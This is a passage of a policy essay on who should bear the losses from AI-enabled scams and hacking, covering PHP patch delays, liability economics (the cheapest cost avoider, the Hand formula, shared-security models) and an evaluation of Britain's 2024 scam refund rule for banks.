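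Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The lack of mass break-ins doesn't settle this, because it probably had at least two causes. Large hosts had patched before most attackers knew what to look for, which would make the alarm worthwhile. The flaws were also hard to exploit, and Whittaker thinks defenders may not be so lucky next time. Whichever mattered more, delaying the public announcement gave the large hosts a head start.

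The defenders had little money or staff. The PHP security team had published 15 flaws since July and handled more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Whittaker notes that reports were increasing while the number of contributors stayed about the same. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that such software needs sustained investment as well as emergency fixes. An adaptation buffer helps much less if the defenders are already fully occupied.

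### Systems that never get the patch

Millions of PHP sites and servers remained unpatched at the end of October. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or about 15%, ran versions that the PHP project no longer updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. Some other distributors adapt fixes for older versions, but system owners still have to install them.

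Systems that nobody will ever patch change the calculation more than a slower rate of repair does, because extra time can't help them. The table compares the invented rate with two versions based on the evidence. The Glasswing row treats the time to write patches as the time to protect systems, which is generous. The last row uses Cisco's estimate and keeps the invented 60 days for everyone else.

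| Assumption | Exposed after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure halves every 60 days | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Exposure halves every 260 days, the estimate from Glasswing | 79% | 62% | 38% |
| Half of systems never patch; exposure among the rest halves every 60 days | 68% | 56% | 51% |

In the last case, extending the delay from six months to a year protects only about 5% more of the systems. The extra time would do much more good if defenders used it to replace or disconnect the old systems.

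Releasing a patch can put systems that haven't installed it in more danger, because attackers can use it to find the flaw, as an open-weight model did with Firefox in Epoch AI's October test. Flaws are still worth repairing because attackers may find them anyway, but this risk is a reason to help people install patches quickly.

Hosting companies can update thousands of small websites at once. Old industrial equipment is harder to protect, and some of it can't be patched. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch, such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed network logs. These measures and the recovery plans that Toner recommends take time to set up, so a temporary restriction could help here too, provided the owners know they need to act.

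### Who got early access

Glasswing began with organisations that already had some of the best security teams in the world, and there are good reasons for that choice. A repair to Firefox, Windows or Linux can protect people outside Glasswing, while a repair to one hospital's network protects only that hospital. The leading technology companies could also start immediately, and keeping the group small made it easier for Anthropic to control who had the model.

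Anthropic has since added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the group, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry organisation. In August, Anthropic also began using Mythos 5 to scan code for business customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that these customers see the flaws the model finds but can't use it directly. This lets many more defenders benefit without giving each of them a tool that could write exploits. Early access was also less reliable than the partners might have expected, because the government's order in June cut them off from Mythos 5 for two weeks.

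Most schools, local governments and small companies were still outside the group, as were organisations in most countries. IT Brew quoted a researcher who saw "a huge, open question" about how much people with fewer resources would benefit. Organisations outside the group gain when a partner repairs software they use, but only after they install the update. They also have weaknesses that a scan of Firefox or Linux can't find, such as badly configured servers and flaws in programs written for a single office.

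Direct access to Mythos might not have helped these organisations much. A school with no security staff can't do much with a list of 200 flaws. It would probably gain more from automatic updates, or from a hosting company that does the work for it. Similarly, open-source maintainers received thousands of reports in the seven months after the launch, and most of the flaws were still unpatched at the end of that period. The delay gave large companies time to repair a great deal of their own software. To get everyone else's software repaired too, governments and AI companies would have had to pay people to write and install patches from the beginning.

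## The case for charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Open-source maintainers can repair flaws in their software, but if they don't, the people who run the software bear most of the cost of a break-in. Similarly, a phone company could block a scammer's call that spoofs the daughter's number, but it loses nothing if her father sends the money. Supporters of a fourth position would move the loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply, which might be a bank, a software maker or an AI provider. That party would then have a financial reason to act and could choose how. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI companies, which would have a reason to look for risks before releasing a model if they had to pay for harm.

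### The cheapest cost avoider

The *cheapest cost avoider* is the party that can prevent a given harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* explains that he wanted losses to fall on the cheapest avoider, whether or not it was at fault. He aimed to minimise the combined cost of accidents, precautions, spreading the risk and running the legal system. Because precautions count as a cost, preventing every accident would be a mistake. A bank that spent $10,000 to stop a $5,000 scam would make society poorer, even though the father would keep his money.

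The cheapest avoider of a deliberate crime is the criminal, who can prevent the harm by not committing the crime. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that the cheapest avoider may be the user when someone misuses AI on purpose. But a court can't make criminals pay if the police never find them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the disappearing defendant problem. It is especially common in online fraud, so in practice the choice is between the parties that a court or regulator can reach.

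Researchers disagree about whether AI developers are the cheapest avoiders. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several economic analyses that point to developers, especially when models act with little supervision and the companies using them don't understand them well. Jack Solowey argues in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) that providers are unlikely to be the cheapest avoiders when their users break securities law. Both could be right, because a developer can study and correct the mistakes its model makes but often can't tell what a user intends to do with an ordinary-looking answer.

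### The Hand formula

A court may also need to decide whether someone should have taken a particular precaution. The best-known test comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), an American appeals court decision about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who doesn't take the precautions is liable if

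$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a hospital could spend $2,000 to fix a flaw in its server, and a break-in through that flaw would cause $1 million of harm. If the chance of a break-in over the next year is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1,000, and the repair isn't worth the money. If AI makes searching for the flaw so easy that the chance rises to 1%, the expected loss is $10,000, and the hospital should pay for the repair. Delaying the repair can therefore become negligent even though nothing at the hospital has changed.

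Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists use now. Under the modern test, an extra dollar of precaution is worth spending if it reduces expected losses by more than a dollar.

Hand also applied the formula to the party that had suffered the loss. Two men working for other companies had fastened the barge badly, and it drifted into a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak. The court let the barge's owner recover all of the damage from the collision but only two-thirds of that from the sinking.

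### When both sides can take care

If the barge's owner had been sure of recovering its full loss, it would have had less reason to keep an attendant on board. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, states the general result that victims have no financial reason to take care when the injurer always pays in full. Shavell also notes that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. If so, only the cheaper one needs to act. That assumption fails for the cloned-voice scam, because the father can call his daughter back and the bank can delay the payment, and each will stop some scams that the other misses.

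Shavell shows that two kinds of rule can keep both sides careful. Under a *negligence* rule, the bank pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. The bank takes those precautions to avoid paying, which leaves the father to bear any loss, so he stays careful too. Under *strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence*, the bank pays for every scam unless the customer was careless. In Shavell's basic model, both rules produce the best level of care on both sides. The important difference is that the father bears the remaining losses under the negligence rule, while the bank bears them under strict liability.

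A weakness of the negligence rule is that it gives people a reason to carry out a risky activity carefully, but no reason to do less of it. A company that released a dangerous model with reasonable safeguards would pay nothing for the attacks that got through. It might release more such models than it would if it had to pay for all the harm.

### Varian's three kinds of shared security

Security often depends on more than two parties. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) describes three cases using the walls of a city. In the *total effort* case, the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work. In the *weakest link* case, attackers climb over the lowest point, so extra height elsewhere is useless. In the *best shot* case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

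If nobody coordinates the builders, the one with the most to gain relative to his costs does all the work in the total effort and best effort cases, and everyone else relies on him. In the weakest link case, the builder with the least to gain sets the level of effort for the whole city, because any extra effort by the others would be wasted.

| Case | Example in fraud or hacking | Who should face the cost of failure |
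|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The phone company, the bank and the customer each stop some cloned-voice scams | Whoever can add protection most cheaply |
| Weakest link | An intruder enters a company's network through its one unpatched machine | Anyone who falls below a set standard of care |
| Best effort | One good patch for PHP can protect every site that installs it | Whoever can do the job for the least money |

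The examples fit Varian's cases only roughly. In his total effort case, one builder's work is a perfect substitute for another's, so the cheapest builder should do all of it. But a bank and a phone company catch different scams, which is a reason for both to act. Software repair combines two cases, since writing a patch is a best effort problem and installing it across a network is a weakest link problem.

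Restrictions on AI models are closest to the weakest link case. An attacker who can choose between several equally capable models will use the least restricted one, so one provider's strict filter achieves little by itself. Varian shows that strict liability doesn't generally work in this case, and that everyone has to meet a standard of care. But nobody can impose a new standard on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Mapping AI Policy* also warns that rules that bind only established companies may push activity towards less scrupulous providers if new companies can enter the market easily.

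Varian also adds an attacker to the model. If protection costs the defender less, relative to what is at stake, than attacking costs the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If protection costs relatively more, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacks continue. AI can make attacks cheap enough that an attacker who would have given up keeps attacking.

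### Moral hazard and defendants who can't pay

Moving a loss from one party to another can weaken the first party's reason to prevent it. Insurers constantly deal with this problem, called *moral hazard*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists some of their methods, such as leaving the customer with part of the loss, charging riskier customers more and refusing claims from people who broke the policy's terms.

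A bank that has to refund scam victims is in effect insuring them, so it could use insurers' methods, such as deducting a small amount from each refund or refusing one to a customer who ignored a specific warning. But a father who believes his daughter is hurt probably isn't thinking about refunds, so theory alone can't show how much less careful refunds would make customers. Britain's refund rules offer a practical test.

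Another problem is that the party that should pay may not have the money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He can't lose more than $30,000, so he takes only as much care as he would to avoid a $30,000 loss. He also has little reason to buy insurance for the full amount, because 70% of the premium would cover harm he couldn't have paid for anyway.

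Governments could make insurance compulsory. Shavell finds that this helps if insurers can see how careful their customers are and set prices accordingly. If they can't, it could make things worse, because a fully insured company no longer risks even its own assets. Governments could also require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but this would shut out some that could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause. Other options are to regulate safety directly or to extend liability to a richer party that controls the one causing the harm.

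Trout considered whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many start-ups might have gone bankrupt. Those finances are from 2025, and the leading start-ups have since grown so much that the problem now mainly concerns smaller developers. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, concluded that other pressures on developers, such as the race for market share, probably mattered at least as much.

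The same problem affects open-source software. A volunteer may be the only person who can repair a flaw cheaply, but would probably quit if threatened with a bill for every break-in. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes allocating liability based on each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. The volunteer can prevent the harm but lacks the resources to remedy it, so it makes more sense to pay for the repair than to charge the volunteer for break-ins.

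### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, scams cause losses of $100 million a year. A bank can spend $10 million to prevent 40% of the losses, for example by delaying suspicious payments. An online platform can spend $5 million to prevent 30% by removing fake advertisements. An AI provider can spend $5 million on stricter filters but prevent only 5%, because most of the blocked attackers switch to another model. If each measure prevents the same share of whatever losses the others leave, the bank and platform together reduce losses to $100 million × 0.6 × 0.7 = $42 million.

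| Who acts | Spending ($m) | Remaining losses ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| AI provider | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Platform | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Bank | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Bank and platform | 15 | 42 | 57 |
| All three | 20 | 39.9 | 59.9 |

The total is lowest when the bank and the platform act and the provider doesn't. Adding the provider's filters would cost $5 million and save $2.1 million. They would be worth the money only if they stopped more than about 12% of the remaining $42 million in losses.

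The platform prevents the most harm per dollar, so a rule that charged only the cheapest avoider would charge the platform. The bank would then have no reason to act, and the total would be $75 million. If the bank and the platform each bear half the losses, both act, because the bank spends $10 million to reduce its share by $14 million and the platform spends $5 million to reduce its share by $9 million.

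Exempting the provider is the better choice in this example, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. If all three split the losses equally, the bank would save only $9.3 million by spending $10 million, so it would stop. The provider still wouldn't act, because its filters would save it little more than $1 million. Only the platform would act, and the total would rise from $57 million to $75 million.

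Whether to charge the provider depends mainly on how easily attackers can switch to another model. Suppose the provider's filters at first block the attackers responsible for 20% of the losses. If three-quarters of those attackers succeed with another model, the filters prevent 5% of the losses. If only 40% do, the filters prevent 12%, which is just enough to justify their cost.

Making the provider pay for written scams and voice clones would probably prevent little, because scammers can switch to small open models. Switching is harder for attackers who need a model for the most advanced hacking. It might therefore be reasonable to charge the same provider for advanced hacking but not for scams.

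Scammers can also target another bank's customers if only one bank delays payments, so the 40% is realistic only if the rule covers every bank. The example also assumes that the bank and the platform don't mostly catch the same scams. If they did, more than $42 million of losses would remain, and paying for both measures would be harder to justify.

### Fairness to victims

Most people would find it unfair to make the father bear the loss because he could have called his daughter back, and it is also doubtful economics. The call would cost him almost nothing, so on a narrow reading he is the cheapest avoider. But a precaution that frightened people often fail to take isn't a cheap way to prevent scams.

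Some people would object to this approach even if the costs were estimated better. *The Domain of Torts* argues that American law ignores cost-benefit analysis when someone seeks a purely private benefit. Anyone who exposes others to a risk that those others don't impose on them in return has to pay for the harm, however valuable the activity is. The law minimises total costs only when the activity also benefits the public. AI models are hard to classify this way because providers profit from them, but defenders also use them to repair software that everyone relies on.

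Efficient incentives can also conflict with compensating victims. Shavell points out that if injurers paid the state for the harm they caused and victims bore their own losses, both would take the right amount of care. But the father would get nothing back, and a government that wants to refund him may have to accept some moral hazard.

In *Who Pays?*, Surnow (2026) writes that the law usually holds a company liable when it suffers a cyber attack. Surnow considers this unfair when the company took reasonable care and the software maker was at fault.

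### Costs that are hard to measure and keep changing

The worked example is simple because it states what every precaution costs and prevents, which courts rarely know. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises an argument by the economist Mario Rizzo that the search for the cheapest avoider is an illusion, because technology keeps changing and nobody can measure social costs objectively. Rizzo prefers strict liability for whoever caused the harm. That rule is simpler when one party clearly caused it, but a scam passes through an AI provider, a phone company and at least two banks.

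The parties may not know which of them can prevent the harm most cheaply either. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2004), in *Least Cost Avoidance*, show that if neither of two parties can predict which one a court will hold liable, both take too little care. They find that regulation removes this problem. A regulator could, for example, tell banks in advance which payments to delay.

*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply the probabilities and losses for the Hand formula. Those assessments might show what a provider knew, but not how many of the attackers it blocked later succeeded with another company's model.

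Some decisions don't need precise numbers. In the worked example, once the platform has acted, the bank's measure is worth its cost if it prevents more than about 14% of the remaining losses, so the bank should act even if the estimate of 40% is far too high. The decision about the provider is much more sensitive to the estimate, because it depends on whether the filters prevent 5% or 12%, and nobody has measured how many attackers switch.

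The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply may change over time. According to Surnow, the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. When operators had years to install a patch, leaving the job to them was relatively cheap. Now that they have less than two days, it may be cheaper for software makers to prevent the flaws, particularly if AI also reduces the cost of rewriting old code.

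A law that names the bank or the software maker as the responsible party can become outdated in the same way. A general duty of reasonable care is easier to adapt, because courts can reconsider the probability of an attack and the cost of preventing it in each case. But companies must then guess what a court will consider reasonable, which brings back the uncertainty that leads them to take too little care.

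## British banks made to refund scam victims

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending money. The rule moved losses from victims to payment firms on a known date, so it is the best recent test of whether making companies liable for losses gets them to invest in prevention. The scam figures don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't, but the bank owes the same refund either way.

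### What the rule requires

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) wrote the rule for Faster Payments, the system for near-instant transfers between British accounts. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities. The PSR first proposed a maximum refund of £415,000 per claim, but cut it to £85,000 shortly before the rule took effect.

Suppose the father who heard his daughter's cloned voice lived in Britain and sent the scammer £4,000. His bank could deduct up to £100, and would normally have to pay him the remaining £3,900 within five business days. It would then collect half of that, £1,950, from the firm that held the mule account. The bank could pause the five-day deadline if it needed more information, but it would have to decide within 35 business days.

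The bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough. The rule resembles Shavell's strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, but it requires much less care from the victim. Customers must also report the scam within 13 months of the last payment. If a customer's vulnerability made it harder to resist the scam, the bank can't deduct the £100 or refuse the claim for lack of care.

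The rule excludes transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between two accounts at the same firm, and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. A dispute with a genuine seller over poor goods doesn't count as a scam.

### Who paid before

Many banks were already refunding victims under a voluntary code that began in May 2019. By 2022 the code covered about 90% of the relevant transactions. In 2023, firms that had signed it refunded 68% of their customers' scam losses, compared with 17% at firms that hadn't signed. The victim's own bank paid these refunds, and the firm that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing.

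The new rule therefore changed some firms' costs much more than others:

| Firm's role in the scam | Before October 2024 | Since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the money, had signed the code | Usually refunded the victim and bore the whole cost | Bears half of each required refund |
| Sent the money, hadn't signed | Rarely refunded the victim | Bears half |
| Received the money | Generally paid nothing | Bears half |

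If liability drives investment, firms that hadn't signed the code should change the most, and so should the controls on accounts that receive stolen money. A signatory had less new reason to stop its own customers from paying scammers, and its share of each refund could even fall.

### How the evaluation worked

The main evidence comes from *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. It used payment data from 23 firms that handle about 95% of Faster Payments, 15 replies to a voluntary survey, and 25 interviews, 11 of them with payment firms. The rule applied to the whole market at once, so there was no control group, and the evaluation covers only the rule's first year.

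Frontier Economics compared that year with April to December 2023. It treated January to September 2024 as a transition, because the PSR had published the final policy in December 2023 and firms were already preparing. It dated each scam by when the victim paid, and counted only losses that victims reported within six months. Without that limit, the older scams would have had more time to come to light. The comparison took this form:

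$$Y_t = \alpha + \beta_1 T_t + \beta_2 P_t + \text{summer effects} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the amount lost to scams in month $t$, $T_t$ is 1 during the transition, and $P_t$ is 1 once the rule is in force. The summer effects account for the yearly summer peak in losses, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the variation the equation doesn't otherwise explain. The important number is $\beta_2$, the change in monthly losses from the 2023 level after the rule came into force, though it doesn't show how much of that change the rule caused.

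### What the firms did

Twenty of the 23 firms improved their systems for spotting suspicious outgoing payments. About 15 changed their warnings to customers, and about 12 intervened more often before a risky payment went through. Staff call this "breaking the spell". It can take several calls, sometimes lasting hours, and some customers still insist on paying.

One firm that hadn't signed the code expected its annual scam losses to rise from a relatively small amount to between £15 million and £20 million. After a review led by its chief executive, the firm began holding suspicious payments until staff had checked them. It told Frontier Economics that the new exposure was "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

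Signatories mostly said they would have improved their controls on outgoing payments even without the rule. For mule accounts, however, one large bank said that without the rule it wouldn't have made major changes to its controls at the same time as another big programme. These statements are somewhat credible because firms that have to pay the refunds have little reason to exaggerate the rule's benefits.

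Frontier Economics sorted the firms' written answers into types of action and found about eight significant increases per firm outside the code, compared with about seven per signatory. The clearest difference was in payment delays, which six of the 12 firms outside the code had introduced or changed, compared with two of the 11 signatories. The sorting was subjective, so the interviews are better evidence that liability mattered.

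In 2024, one signatory introduced new detection rules and an indicator in its app that shows customers whether the bank is really calling them. Reports of scammers posing as the bank then fell by more than 70%. The indicator works equally well against a human impostor and a cloned voice, but it wouldn't have helped a father who thought he was talking to his daughter.

Publicity had much less effect than liability. Since October 2023, the PSR has published tables comparing the 14 largest banking groups on scam rates and refunds. Executives used the tables to compare their firms with others, but most interviewees didn't mention them until asked. Customers didn't leave the low-ranked banks in noticeably larger numbers.

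### Losses and refunds

In the year after the rule took effect, losses averaged £6.1 million a month less than in 2023, a fall of about 21%, or £73 million a year. Moving the start of the transition by three months either way gives a fall of £5.5 million to £7.0 million a month.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to scams per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
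| Average scam payment | £779 | £749 |
| Share of losses refunded, all firms | 54% | 65% |
| Share refunded by signatories of the old code | 64% | 73% |
| Share refunded by other firms | 16% | 35% |

Losses from impersonation and romance scams, which AI can help criminals run, clearly fell. The number of scam payments fell at first but then rose, and by June 2025 it was above its 2023 peak. Much of the increase came from purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive. Some firms also reported that criminals were asking victims for several small payments to avoid detection. Small payments are very hard for banks to police, because checking them all would overwhelm staff and delay too many honest customers.

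The firms with the worst records improved the most. Before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total incoming transfers, as the best. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some firms did not improve. Outgoing fraud followed a similar pattern, with cuts of 43% to 88% at the five worst firms.

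Refunds still depend heavily on where the victim banks. Individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses. The rates vary partly because firms keep records differently and their customers fall for different kinds of scam, but firms also interpret the rule differently. One firm rejected 28% of claims by value because the customer hadn't taken enough care, while most of the larger firms rejected almost none for that reason.

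### Whether the rule caused the fall

The pattern across firms is consistent with liability driving the improvement, but regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern. Some of the firms with the highest fraud rates in 2023 probably had an unusually bad year and would have improved without any rule. Frontier Economics added to this problem by deliberately including some firms that had ranked badly in earlier data.

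Even so, a 25-fold gap between firms is probably too large to be mostly due to luck. Regression to the mean also can't explain why total losses fell, since firms that were lucky in 2023 should have got worse. But it does make the cuts of 52% to 94% a poor guide to what liability alone would achieve at a badly protected firm.

Firms outside the code may also have been catching up. Many started with weaker controls, and regulators were already pressing the industry to deal with mule accounts. The largest banks had since 2020 used a service that checks whether the name on an account matches the one the payer typed, and it expanded to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024.

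A harder problem is that a new law took effect on 30 October 2024, 23 days after the refund rule, and gave firms more time to hold payments they suspected were fraudulent. Comparing losses before and after October 2024 can't separate the effects of the two. They probably worked together, since the refund rule gave firms a reason to stop a suspicious payment and the new law gave them time to investigate it.

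The evaluation also provides little evidence about scams that victims are slow to discover. The six-month limit excludes about a fifth of losses by value, including many investment scams, which made up 29% of losses in April 2023. Refundee, a company that helps victims make claims, found that victims may take 18 months on average to report investment scams. Frontier Economics considers it plausible that the excluded losses fell as much as the others, because firms have at least as much reason to prevent large losses as small ones.

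That assumption is doubtful. Customers have only 13 months from their last payment to report a scam, so firms may never have to refund many of the scams that take longest to discover. The £85,000 limit also weakens the incentive to prevent the largest losses. Refundee's clients may be slower to report than most victims, but even if the typical delay is somewhat shorter, many victims would still be too late to claim.

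### Why the banks' own figures rose

Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, seem to contradict the evaluation. They show APP scam losses rising by 19% in 2025, from £484 million to £576 million. Frontier Economics explains that UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, so the 2025 total includes many investment scams from before the rule.

This explains only part of the difference. When Frontier Economics left out investment scams and used the date of claim for its own data, losses were still 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's data showed a rise of 21%. The evaluation cites these figures as a sign that the two datasets agree. They do, but both increases count against the claim that fraud fell by a fifth.

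Some of the gap may come from other scams that victims report late, such as romance scams. The second half of 2025 also includes three months after the evaluation's last month, and Frontier Economics had to estimate those months in its own data. Another possible cause is that firms supplied their data between December 2025 and February 2026, less than six months after the scams of September 2025, so losses for the last month or two may look too low. Fraud probably fell in the rule's first year, but perhaps by less than 21%, and the fall may not have lasted.

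UK Finance's figures also cast doubt on the increase in refunds. By its count, victims got back 68% of their losses in 2023 and 64% in 2025. Its totals include transfers within a single bank, which the rule doesn't cover, and it treats recovered money and some cryptocurrency payments differently. The evidence of improvement is stronger for firms outside the old code than for the whole market, because those firms' refund rate more than doubled on a consistent measure.

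### Where the scammers went

UK Finance has also warned that if banks close one weakness in isolation, criminals will exploit others. Fraud did grow in several places the rule doesn't reach:

| Type of fraud | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| APP scams paid to accounts abroad | £21 million | £60 million |
| APP scams paid to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |
| APP scams between accounts at the same firm | Under 2,000 cases | Nearly 18,000 cases |
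| Unauthorised fraud, such as use of stolen card details | £709 million | £703 million |

The payments abroad are the strongest sign of displacement. Losses on these payments were steady from 2020 to 2023, then nearly tripled as British firms tightened their checks on mule accounts. Criminals who can't easily use a British account have a reason to use a foreign one.

The cryptocurrency figures are weaker evidence. Those losses were already growing before the PSR settled the rule, and they fell slightly after it took effect. Many firms also include them in their ordinary scam figures, so adding them to the total would count some losses twice. The number of transfers within a single firm rose much more than the losses from them.

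Total unauthorised fraud stayed about the same, which suggests that scammers didn't switch to stealing card details on a large scale. But card fraud rose by £44 million, while remote banking fraud fell by £48 million.

Firms disagreed about whether their work on APP scams had helped against other fraud. Many said better monitoring caught several kinds of fraud at once. Others, especially smaller firms, said they had moved staff and money away from other risks because refunds are an immediate and visible loss. Frontier Economics couldn't determine how much of the growth in other fraud the rule had caused.

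### Whether customers became less careful

Frontier Economics found no evidence that the rule had increased moral hazard among customers. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims, by value, for lack of care. The share of claims from repeat claimants was rising, but it had been rising before the rule and rose no faster afterwards.

All of this is weak evidence on whether refunds make customers careless. Before October 2024, firms didn't record which claims they rejected for lack of care, and some said gross negligence was too hard to prove. In January 2025, only 24% of people in a PSR survey knew the rule existed. Most customers therefore can't have become careless because of it, but that could change as more of them learn about it. People who had already received a refund were much more confident of getting their money back if they were scammed in future (53%) than people who had never been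 scammed (25%).

Some firms expected carelessness to show up first in small purchases. One gave the example of a customer who buys expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace and has no reason to check the seller if the bank will cover the loss. Purchase scam payments have increased by more than 10% since the rule began. This doesn't show that customers are less careful, because criminals moving to smaller payments to avoid detection would cause the same increase.

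Customers can also invent a scam to get a refund. Firms in one survey suspected about 2,600 such cases a quarter after the rule took effect, up from 1,500 before. A few firms accounted for the whole increase. Confirmed cases made up only 0.5% of claims by value, though a false claim is hard to disprove within the time limits.

### Whether it was worth the cost

The rule cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on top of refunds. Most of this went on preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims, settling disputes and reporting. Frontier Economics subtracts these costs from the £73 million fall in losses, then adjusts the result for scams that the main figures leave out:

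| £ million a year | Higher cost estimate | Lower cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | 73 | 73 |
| Firms' added costs | −56 | −44 |
| **Net benefit** | **17** | **29** |
| Assumed fall in scams not yet reported | 18 | 18 |
| Increase in scams paid to accounts abroad | −39 | −39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4** | **8** |

The table leaves out the increase in the share of losses refunded, worth about £39 million a year to victims, because a refund moves money from a firm to a customer without reducing the total loss. Firms' total spending on refunds didn't change, because losses fell as the share refunded rose.

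The first result assumes that the rule caused the whole fall in losses. To cover the lower cost estimate, the rule must have caused at least about 60% of the fall, and to cover the higher one, about 77%. The adjusted result also assumes that the rule caused the whole increase in scams abroad, which is probably too pessimistic. But the £18 million depends on the doubtful assumption about scams that victims discover late. Without that assumption, the adjusted result would be a loss of £10 million to £22 million.

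Frontier Economics still thinks the net benefit is probably positive, because without the rule fraud might have grown as people made more payments online and criminals got better AI tools. If losses would otherwise have grown by 10%, the rule saved roughly £35 million a year more than the table shows, which could easily change the answer. Nobody knows whether they would have, so the financial case for the first year is close to break-even and very uncertain in both directions.

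The table doesn't put a monetary value on some important effects. Frontier Economics estimates that there were 34,800 fewer scams a year, which would have spared about 29,600 people long-term effects such as anxiety or loss of trust. Banks also delayed or questioned more genuine payments, which is their version of the misuse-use tradeoff. A delay can stop a business from paying its staff on time. Firms didn't provide comparable figures for how many genuine payments they held up.

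The costs were also spread unevenly across firms. One firm's annual refund bill fell by £14 million while another's rose by £18 million, and for one firm the increase equalled 2.6% of revenue. Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees complained that online platforms and phone companies, where much of the fraud begins, bear none of the cost.

### Claims up to March 2026

The latest figures, from the PSR (2026), cover the rule's first 18 months. Firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified. The 88% isn't comparable with the evaluation's 65%, because it leaves out claims that firms rejected. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which roughly 301,500 qualified.

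Firms settled 82% of claims within five business days. In the first quarter of 2026, they rejected only 2% for customers' lack of care, so there is still no sign that customers are becoming more careless, though the rejection rate remains a weak measure of this.

Refunds reached £72.6 million that quarter, the most since the rule began. Some increase was likely even if fraud stayed the same, because the rule covers only payments made since October 2024 and victims are still discovering scams from its first year. The number of qualifying claims rose 5% from the previous quarter but was 6% lower than in the third quarter of 2025.

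## Card and cash-machine fraud moved between banks, shops and customers

The British refund rule has been in force for only two years. Banks, shops and customers have been passing card fraud losses to one another for much longer, and some results now cover a decade or more.

### Disputed withdrawals in America and Britain

The best-known example comes from Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who studied cash-machine fraud in the early 1990s. His *Liability and Computer Security* describes how an American customer, Dorothy Judd, took Citibank to court over several "phantom withdrawals", which appeared on her statements but which she said she hadn't made. Citibank said she must have made them herself. The judge ruled that the bank couldn't claim its systems were infallible, because customers had no way to disprove it. After that, American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal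 unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud.

British banks kept claiming that their systems were infallible. When customers complained, the banks said they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. One policeman came home from holiday to find six withdrawals, totalling £460, that he didn't remember making. When he complained, his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that nobody at the bank managed security, that its programmers changed the live software as often as twice a week, and that it hadn't investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions.

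Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* found that most cash-machine fraud came from simple mistakes in building and running the systems, not from code-breaking. Banks made those mistakes harder to correct by blaming customers. Dishonest staff could steal from accounts with little fear of being caught, and banks that sent complainants away had no central record of complaints to show them where the fraud was.

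Under the American refund rule, false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. British bankers predicted that a similar rule in Britain would bring a huge number of false claims.

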